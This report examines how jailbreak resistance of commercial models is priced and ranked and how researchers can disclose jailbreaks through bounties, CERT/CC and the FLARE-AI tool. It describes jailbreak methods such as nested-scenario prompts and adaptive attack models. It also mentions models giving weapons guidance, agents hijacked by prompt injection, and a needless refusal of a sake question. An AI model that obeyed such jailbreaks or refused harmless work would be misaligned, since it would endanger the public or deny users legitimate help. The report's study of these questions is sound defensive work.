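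The report has a more careful estimate for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak but wants to be sure it is reliable. Outside biology, this is $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini. The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for Gemini either. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, explained in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that developers had started with safeguards for biology. That suggests Google and SpaceXAI could protect the other domains better too.

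Automated graders judged whether each answer was a success. When FAR.AI compared their judgments with people's on 600 answers, the graders had wrongly accepted only 2.3% of the failures but missed 23.6% of the real successes. If they miss successes evenly, a technique has to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. FAR.AI admits that it may have missed some jailbreaks but doesn't think this affects the ranking. But the 600 answers included no real successes against Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so FAR.AI couldn't measure how often the graders miss successes on those models.

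FAR.AI also says that a good result doesn't certify a model as secure. Its prices are for an attacker who already has the software. It didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, and it left out every attack that adapts to the target's replies.

The ranking also doesn't account for needless refusals. Gleave said on the podcast that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to a weaker model.

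### What a failed search shows

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 techniques at $6 each and they all fail. If each technique has the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of 1,000 failures is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

This is about 5% when *p* is 0.3%. If *p* were any higher, a search of this size would have found something at least 95% of the time. For *N* failures, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*N*, which statisticians call the rule of three. An attacker would then need at least *N*/3 tries on average, so if each try costs *c*, the expected cost of a success is at least about

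*cN*/3

In this example the bound is $2,000, a third of what the tester spent. A search twice as large would have doubled the bound without any change to the model. The bound would also be $2,000 whether the model would cost $2,500 or $2 million to break.

The bound also applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker will pay less. If the true average is $2,000, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding before spending that much. FAR.AI's report therefore overstates its result when it claims 95% confidence that an attacker "will have to spend at least $14.2k".

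FAR.AI uses the same rule. Its formula multiplies the cost of testing one combination by the number of combinations tried per success, and counts zero successes as 3.

Its figure of $14,200 is hard to reproduce, though. The report gives the same figure for an attacker who runs a full test of 103 requests on every combination and for one who drops a combination after eight unpromising requests. If every combination is dropped after eight requests, the formula implies that the second attacker would pay about a thirteenth as much, or roughly $1,100.

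The report also gives $14,200 for Grok in biology. But FAR.AI found 63 Grok jailbreaks at $58 each, so it spent only about $3,650 on its whole random search of Grok, and a third of that is about $1,200. The $14,200 seems to be a common ceiling that assumes the full test is run every time. The ranking doesn't depend on this figure, because 63 and 18 successes in 1,000 are clearly different from none.

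The combinations were not independent either. They all drew on the same 67 techniques, so a safeguard that recognises one technique may defeat hundreds of combinations. A thousand failures may therefore provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones. FAR.AI corrects for near-duplicates, but only among combinations that have some success, so the correction doesn't apply when every combination fails.

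### Attackers who learn

The rule of three also assumes that every try has the same chance of success. An attacker whose chance stays at 0.1% needs 693 tries to have an even chance of at least one success. If the attacker learns enough from each failure to make the next try 1.05 times as likely to succeed, that number falls to about 74.

*Climbing the Hill* (2026) measured this kind of learning in prompt injection. An attack model succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper relative of Sol, within ten tries in 6.1% of cases. After more training against Terra, it succeeded in 45.0%. The researchers couldn't afford to train it against Sol, but the version trained against Terra succeeded against Sol within ten tries in 7.3% of cases.

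The same results show that real attempts are far from independent. The attack model succeeded against Sol on 2.9% of single tries. At least one of ten independent tries would then succeed about 25% of the time, more than three times the actual rate for ten tries.

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because running them for so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. It acknowledges that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Its estimates are therefore least reliable for Fable 5 and Sol.

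Schechter defined the cost to break as the lowest cost by any method. When a search succeeds, the cost to break can't be much higher than what the search cost, so FAR.AI's figures for Grok and Gemini are upper bounds for anyone with similar software. When one method fails, another may still be cheap, so the $14,000 is at most a lower bound on the cost of FAR.AI's own method.

### The universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol

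On 3 August, five days after the leaderboard's launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. They may have meant the jailbreaks AISI found before OpenAI released the model on 9 July. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* adds that these worked on long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits. The jailbreaks also seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

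AISI's and FAR.AI's results don't contradict each other. FAR.AI ran its test in the week of 13 July, after AISI's findings, and OpenAI had worked in the meantime to block the specific attacks AISI found, so FAR.AI may have faced a stronger system. FAR.AI also tested only chat, while AISI's jailbreaks worked on multi-step agent tasks.

The $14,000 figure is a poor guide to what a jailbreak would cost a skilled attacker. AISI found some of its jailbreaks within hours. At $125 an hour, the rate Schneier used in 1998, ten hours of a specialist's time would cost $1,250. AISI's testers may have had inside information that a criminal would lack, and their salaries are only part of the cost, but $1,250 is less than a tenth of $14,000.

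Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took six hours in April to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. FAR.AI tested the model about two months later and found no universal jailbreaks, even with its expert's combinations. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness by then. If it hadn't, FAR.AI's method missed a jailbreak that AISI had found in six hours.

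Specialists' time may be a better measure for the strongest models. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, although AISI eventually broke every system it tested. Gleave estimates that jailbreaking Anthropic's and OpenAI's current models would take a determined expert weeks. However, the time needed depends on who is doing the work. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues propose measuring the computation an attack uses instead, because attacks that make the same number of attempts can use enormously different amounts of computation.

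None of these measures can be compared directly with an attacker's potential gain, which is the comparison Schechter made for a thief. Somebody who wants to build a weapon may not care about profit. A universal jailbreak is also reusable by definition, so an attacker could spread even a $14,000 price over many requests or buyers.

Attackers can also choose the cheapest model that is good enough for their purpose. Stronger safeguards on Fable 5 would do little to stop someone who can get the same answer from Grok for $58. Models with downloadable weights may be cheaper still. FAR.AI left them off the leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard. According to The Cognitive Revolution, though, FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

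## Reporting a jailbreak to its developer

Suppose Joan Pettifer, a hospital microbiologist who tests chatbots in her spare time, discovers a universal jailbreak that gets models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to answer questions about biological weapons and help with computer attacks. She wants all three companies to block it, and would then like to publish an account of it. The rules for reporting it depend on the company and the kind of harm. If she had instead found a flaw in three web browsers, she could have followed a procedure that researchers and software companies worked out over many years.

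### How software security reached a compromise

In November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that spread across the internet and slowed or disabled thousands of computers. The administrators fighting it had no central place to share what they learned. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC receives reports of flaws, contacts every company with an affected product, helps them coordinate repairs and publishes an advisory.

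In its early years, CERT/CC generally kept a flaw secret until the software's maker fixed it, and gave the maker no deadline. Some researchers complained that makers left flaws open for months because customers did not know about them. From 1993, many of them practised "full disclosure" on a mailing list called Bugtraq, publishing every detail of a flaw, sometimes with a working exploit. They argued that criminals might already know about the flaw, that administrators needed the details to protect themselves, and that companies acted only when embarrassed. The companies answered that full disclosure gave attacks to people who could never have developed them. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called it "information anarchy".

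The compromise was an embargo, a fixed period for the company to fix the flaw before anyone published it. In 2000 CERT/CC adopted a policy of normally publishing 45 days after the first report, even if the company had no fix. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' software, normally allows 90 days. The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry while the researcher waits. This seems to work. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that outside disclosure greatly sped up companies' patches.

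Embargoes did not protect researchers from legal action. In 2008 three MIT students planned a DEF CON talk about flaws in the Boston subway's tickets, and the transit authority got a court order to stop them. The conference had already handed out their slides, and the authority's court filing made more details public. Many companies now include a safe harbour clause in their disclosure policies. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that instruction does not stop a company from suing.

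### What AI companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, including developers of large models and makers of coding assistants. It found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%). About 40% ran bounties, 16% published rules for reports but paid nothing, and the remaining 8% gave only a contact address or similar channel.

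Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws at all. Piao and colleagues counted how often these companies' policies accepted or excluded each kind:

| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model or its private details | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
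| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but they suggest that companies readily accept an AI flaw if it breaks a conventional security rule, such as the rule that one customer cannot read another's data. They are much less willing to accept a flaw that consists of the model producing something it shouldn't. The most common reasons for excluding AI flaws were that the report showed too little effect on security (eight companies) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five companies objected that such flaws are hard to reproduce, and two said they could not patch them.

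A company may fix an AI flaw even if its policy does not mention AI. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no rule on AI flaws but fixed one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. However, a researcher cannot know in advance whether a company without such a rule will fix a flaw.

Piao and colleagues also found that policies lagged behind research. In 2016, academics published the first attack that copied a model through its public interface, but no company in the study explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay for prompt injection was much shorter. Some companies may have accepted both kinds of report earlier under general rules, but the study could not detect this.

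### OpenAI, Google and the others

When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks. Its policy described problems with a model's behaviour as "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and directed people to report them through a separate form that offered no reward.

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse that does not qualify as an ordinary security flaw. It accepts reports of prompt injection that takes control of another person's AI agent, for example to make it leak that person's data. It also accepts reports of harmful actions by OpenAI's own agents, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, and ways to evade bans or other account restrictions.

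Reports of prompt injection must describe an attack that works at least half the time. This makes triage easier, but it excludes some serious attacks. If 1,000 people's agents read hostile text planted on a website, an attack that works 10% of the time would hijack about 100 agents.

Jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI does not want reports of jailbreaks such as those that make a model rude or produce information anyone could easily find with a search engine. Pettifer's finding is much more serious, but OpenAI handles serious jailbreaks through private bounties. It may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Pettifer could ask for an exception, although the condition resembles OpenAI's 2023 objection.

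Google accepts many reports about AI but excludes jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues quote its explanation that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that complete prevention "may be completely infeasible". They also quote its description of abuse risks as "often inherent to product features". According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and prefers people to report them within its products.

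Google's point about a user's own session is reasonable for a conventional bounty, which protects a company's systems and customers. It does not hold for biological weapons, whose victims might never have used the product. Google's other points are about preventing jailbreaks completely, but Pettifer is asking it to block one technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

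Google lets users mark an answer as unsafe, but they receive no acknowledgement and cannot find out whether anybody acts on the report. They can also fill in a legal form explaining why the answer is unlawful in their country. Neither tool has a place to describe a technique that works on many questions.

Meta also excludes jailbreaks, and says it rejects some AI reports because the behaviour "cannot consistently be reproduced". SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excludes "model issues" from its bounty but gives an email address for reporting them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

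Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence, since acknowledging a report creates a record that victims could later use against the company. Legal scholars raised this possibility in 2024. Understaffing on the team that reads reports would explain the silence equally well, and the SpaceXAI case is a single report.

Pettifer therefore has these choices:

| Channel | Would it take her jailbreak? | Terms |
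|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Probably not | Exceptions at OpenAI's discretion |
| OpenAI's private biology bounty | The biological part, if OpenAI admits her | Confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | The biological part, if Anthropic admits her | Confidentiality agreement that lasts after the repair |
| Anthropic's programme for computer attacks | The computer-attack part, if it works on Fable 5 | No confidentiality agreement or payment; she may tell other developers |
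| Google's AI bounty | No | Google prefers reports within its products |
| CERT/CC | Yes | It can contact all three companies but cannot make them act |

She could describe the same technique to Anthropic twice, under opposite rules on secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the programme for computer attacks after the government forced it to withdraw Fable 5. They may be right about the timing, but the case for secrecy is also stronger in biology. A company can patch software that a jailbroken model has learned to attack, but nobody can immunise people against a new disease in a few weeks. This is a good reason to keep the model's answers secret, but a weaker reason to keep a technique secret after every affected company has blocked it.

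### Whether testing is allowed at all

Pettifer may have broken the companies' usage policies in finding the jailbreak, since testers have to ask for what those policies forbid. A company could close her account or, less likely, sue her. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of the others. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a clause covering security research may not protect someone researching a subject that the same policy excludes.

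*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre of MIT and co-authors, proposed two protections for researchers. The first was a legal safe harbour, in which developers would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the rules for disclosure. Because a company can also stop research by closing a researcher's account, the paper proposed that independent reviewers, such as universities, help decide who may test, or at least that suspended researchers have a fair way to appeal.

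OpenAI relies partly on bans to stop attackers who need weeks of help, and it would lose that protection if criminals could avoid a ban by claiming to be researchers. Approving researchers in advance would solve this for people at universities, but Pettifer tests in her spare time, so an appeal would suit her better. OpenAI could suspend her account when its monitoring detected her questions, and restore it once she had submitted a report and shown that she had not shared the answers.

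Longpre and different colleagues introduced FLARE-AI, their reporting tool, in 2026. They still described safe harbour as essential, and acknowledged that a better form does not settle whether a researcher is legally liable.

### The dispute over confidentiality

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main complaints about Anthropic's and OpenAI's private bounties are that the confidentiality agreements are too broad, researchers cannot see the grading criteria, and the companies judge reports about their own products.

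The agreements are a particular problem for Pettifer because her jailbreak works on three companies' models. If she reports it through OpenAI's bounty, it is unclear whether she may tell Anthropic or Google. She could contact the others before signing anything, but Google has no suitable channel and Anthropic's biology bounty has its own agreement. Developers most need to share jailbreaks that affect several of them, and these terms make it harder for her to tell them all.

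Unlike traditional embargoes, these agreements have no fixed end. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty, asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Some ordinary software bounties now have similar agreements, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who think these are eroding the older compromise.

The second complaint is about hidden criteria. If Pettifer's report fails, she cannot tell whether the answers were too vague or the grader made a mistake. But a full marking scheme for a question about biological weapons would list the main points of a correct answer, so publishing it could help an attacker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask companies to publish criteria that would let a biosecurity expert judge whether a report qualifies. A company could publish the required level of detail and accuracy without publishing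 the answers.

Their complaint that developers grade reports about their own models is stronger. Developers like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to reject a report that would undermine the announcement. Even FAR.AI, which tests models before release for many developers, gets no guarantee that they will act on its findings. The severity scale drafted by Anthropic and its partners would not remove the incentive to reject reports.

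Confidentiality does have a purpose. If Pettifer posted her jailbreak on social media, anyone could use it until the companies blocked it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that this would be dangerous, and mention a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks. Her evidence is also more sensitive than a typical bug report, because instructions for growing a pathogen remain useful after the model stops giving them, whereas the steps for triggering Heartbleed lose most of their value once servers are patched.

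How long each detail should stay secret depends on the danger it poses. The harmful answers should stay secret permanently. The exact prompts should stay secret at least until all three companies have blocked the technique, and perhaps longer, because attackers might be able to adapt them. But the public could safely learn much sooner that a universal jailbreak existed, which models it affected and how long each company took to respond.

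Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose something close to this. Their agreement would still keep harmful answers and complete prompts confidential, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period. They could also inform governments and other affected developers. This would preserve most of the protection that confidentiality provides, though companies would lose control over when the public hears of a failure.

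Very strict terms can also backfire, because a researcher who refuses them might publish everything or sell the jailbreak. When OpenAI announced its bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected their reports. They also pointed out that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report anything. These comments don't establish how many capable testers stayed away.

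### Flaws that outlast an embargo

An embargo is based on the assumption that the company can fix the problem before the embargo ends. OpenAI's and Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks cast doubt on this, and CNAS likewise argues that a safeguard trained on examples will always have some gaps.

Pettifer's 90-day deadline is useful because the companies could block her technique in that time, even though their models will still be vulnerable to other jailbreaks when it ends. Hardware makers faced a similar problem with Spectre, a set of processor weaknesses that still has no general fix. The researchers who discovered Spectre told manufacturers in mid-2017, and the manufacturers used the time before it became public in January 2018 to prepare partial defences.

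AI companies can also deploy a fix to all users at once, which software makers often can't. OpenAI can change a classifier on its own servers and protect every request that passes through it. A browser's maker has to wait for millions of people to install an update, so publishing a flaw after it is repaired still endangers people who haven't updated. One might therefore expect shorter embargoes for jailbreaks of hosted models.

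This advantage disappears with downloadable models. A developer cannot add a safeguard to copies that people already have, so there is no repair to wait for, and a jailbreak may keep working for as long as anyone uses the model. The developer could still use the warning to improve its next model, and companies that run the model for customers could add their own filters.

The hard case is a technique that a developer can block only by refusing many harmless requests. Pettifer could wait longer, but the developer might never find a better fix. A general announcement at the deadline would at least let customers and governments take the risk into account.

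### A clearing house for jailbreaks

In the short term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to run a year-round paid reporting programme covering weapons and computer attacks. Researchers could appeal to an independent expert if the company graded a report too low. The company would need its leaders' approval to overrule the expert and would publish how often it did so. Developers would also share jailbreaks and defences through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have already agreed to do this.

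Their longer-term proposal is an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. The clearing house would check Pettifer's identity, and she would then submit her jailbreak once. Its staff and outside specialists would reproduce the jailbreak and grade it against a common standard. They would then tell all three developers and the relevant government agencies at the same time, and set an embargo. When the embargo ended, the clearing house would help her publish, pay her from a fund supported by the developers, and add the case to public statistics on how quickly each company fixes problems.

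The clearing house would solve most of her problems, because she would not need three companies' permission and no company would grade its own failure. But it would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and foreign governments would want to steal, and it would depend on money from the companies it judged. It also could not force Google to repair anything, though publishing repair times might embarrass a slow company, as CERT/CC's deadlines did.

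CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) assess jailbreaks, authorise public disclosure and meet with developers every month. A government can protect secrets and require companies to cooperate more easily than a new non-profit can. However, the NSA is a poor choice to decide when disclosure happens, because it spies on foreign computers as well as helping to defend American ones, and so might see value in a jailbreak that the public would rather have fixed.

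### How FLARE-AI works

Part of this system already exists. FLARE-AI, short for "Flaw Reporting for AI", is a free tool that Longpre and colleagues built with help from CERT/CC, MITRE and several developers. It creates one report that a researcher can send to many organisations.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three let people report anonymously, and eight coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report. The shortest form had seven fields and the longest had 53. Almost no forms included a question about whether the researcher had already made the flaw public, though recipients said they needed to know this to decide how urgent it was. They found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affected those competitors too.

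In a consultation with 49 people from 32 organisations, many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Researchers wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to reproduce a flaw. Developers said that naming only "Claude", for instance, was not enough, because they also needed to know the version, the settings and whether the person reporting the flaw had used the website or another company's product.

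FLARE-AI has eight steps, from classifying the flaw to sending the report. Pettifer would begin with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm? She answers no, so the tool treats it as a possible danger and does not ask about an incident.
- Could somebody with bad intentions use it? She answers yes, and the tool adds questions about attackers.
- Does it involve sexual images of children? She answers no. If she had answered yes, the tool would have stopped the normal process and directed her to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such evidence can itself be a crime.

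Next, she identifies the affected models and describes the jailbreak, its possible effects and how to reproduce it, and she can attach evidence. The tool uses her earlier answers to find the company policies that the model's behaviour may violate. Only six fields are required, though a full report can have up to 30.

The tool then produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. FLARE-AI does not keep a copy by default, so Pettifer can download the report and handle it herself. If she wants the tool to send the report, it uses the models she named to suggest recipients, which may include developers, CERT/CC and other coordinators, and databases of AI incidents. It sends the report through the recipients' own software or official email addresses.

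Some of the databases on that list publish what they receive, so sending them a working jailbreak could end her embargo on the first day. She could send the full report to the three developers and CERT/CC, and wait before informing the databases.

FLARE-AI saves Pettifer from filling in the same details on several forms, but it can't change the companies' rules. Google could still consider jailbreaks out of scope, even if the report is perfectly formatted. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers use early versions to report real flaws they had already found, then fixed confusing terms and added missing options. They have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also warn that small developers may struggle to connect their systems to it.

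### The "Inception" jailbreak

CERT/CC has already handled a case much like Pettifer's. David Kuszmar reported a jailbreak he called Inception, which used one imaginary scenario inside another to get past a model's safeguards. According to CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), it worked with almost the same wording on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Jacob Liddle reported another jailbreak that affected seven of them.

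CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published general descriptions of both jailbreaks on 25 April. Most of the companies had 50 days' notice, slightly more than CERT/CC usually gives, but X had only 17.

The CERT Coordination Center rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but worried that the same weakness affected so many products. It wrote that various companies had responded and changed their services, but its records for seven companies contain a statement only from DeepSeek. DeepSeek called Inception a traditional jailbreak, denied that it was a flaw in the system's architecture, and said the model had made up the confidential settings it appeared to reveal.

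In July 2026, Kuszmar described his wider work in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum (Kuszmar, 2026). He had found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. He reported those two to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". In the article, he also called for slower deployment of language models, more openness from developers and large-scale research into the models' safety.

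A few days before Anthropic's stock market launch in November 2026, he tried Inception again. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news article of 5 December, he says that Claude was still vulnerable to the same prompts and that Anthropic did not answer his reports. He also links this to the incidents in which Claude agents broke into outside systems, but those had a different immediate cause, since Anthropic had turned off its usual safeguards for the tests.

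His complaint about Inception is one person's account, and it doesn't show how useful Claude's answers were. The models he studied gave recipes for petrol bombs and advice on enriching uranium, and useful help with uranium enrichment would benefit an attacker far more than a petrol bomb recipe. Anthropic may also have blocked the jailbreak on the models it offered in 2025 and failed to check their successors, but the "resolved" status was no longer accurate if the original prompts worked again.

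Developers can easily rerun the prompts from an old report whenever they release a model, even though they cannot test every variation of a jailbreak. Penmoor's testers returned to try the same route after the company made its repairs. CERT/CC's process did not require anyone to repeat the test for Inception, and CERT/CC still states in its public note, last revised on 29 April 2025, that companies have altered their services to prevent the jailbreak.
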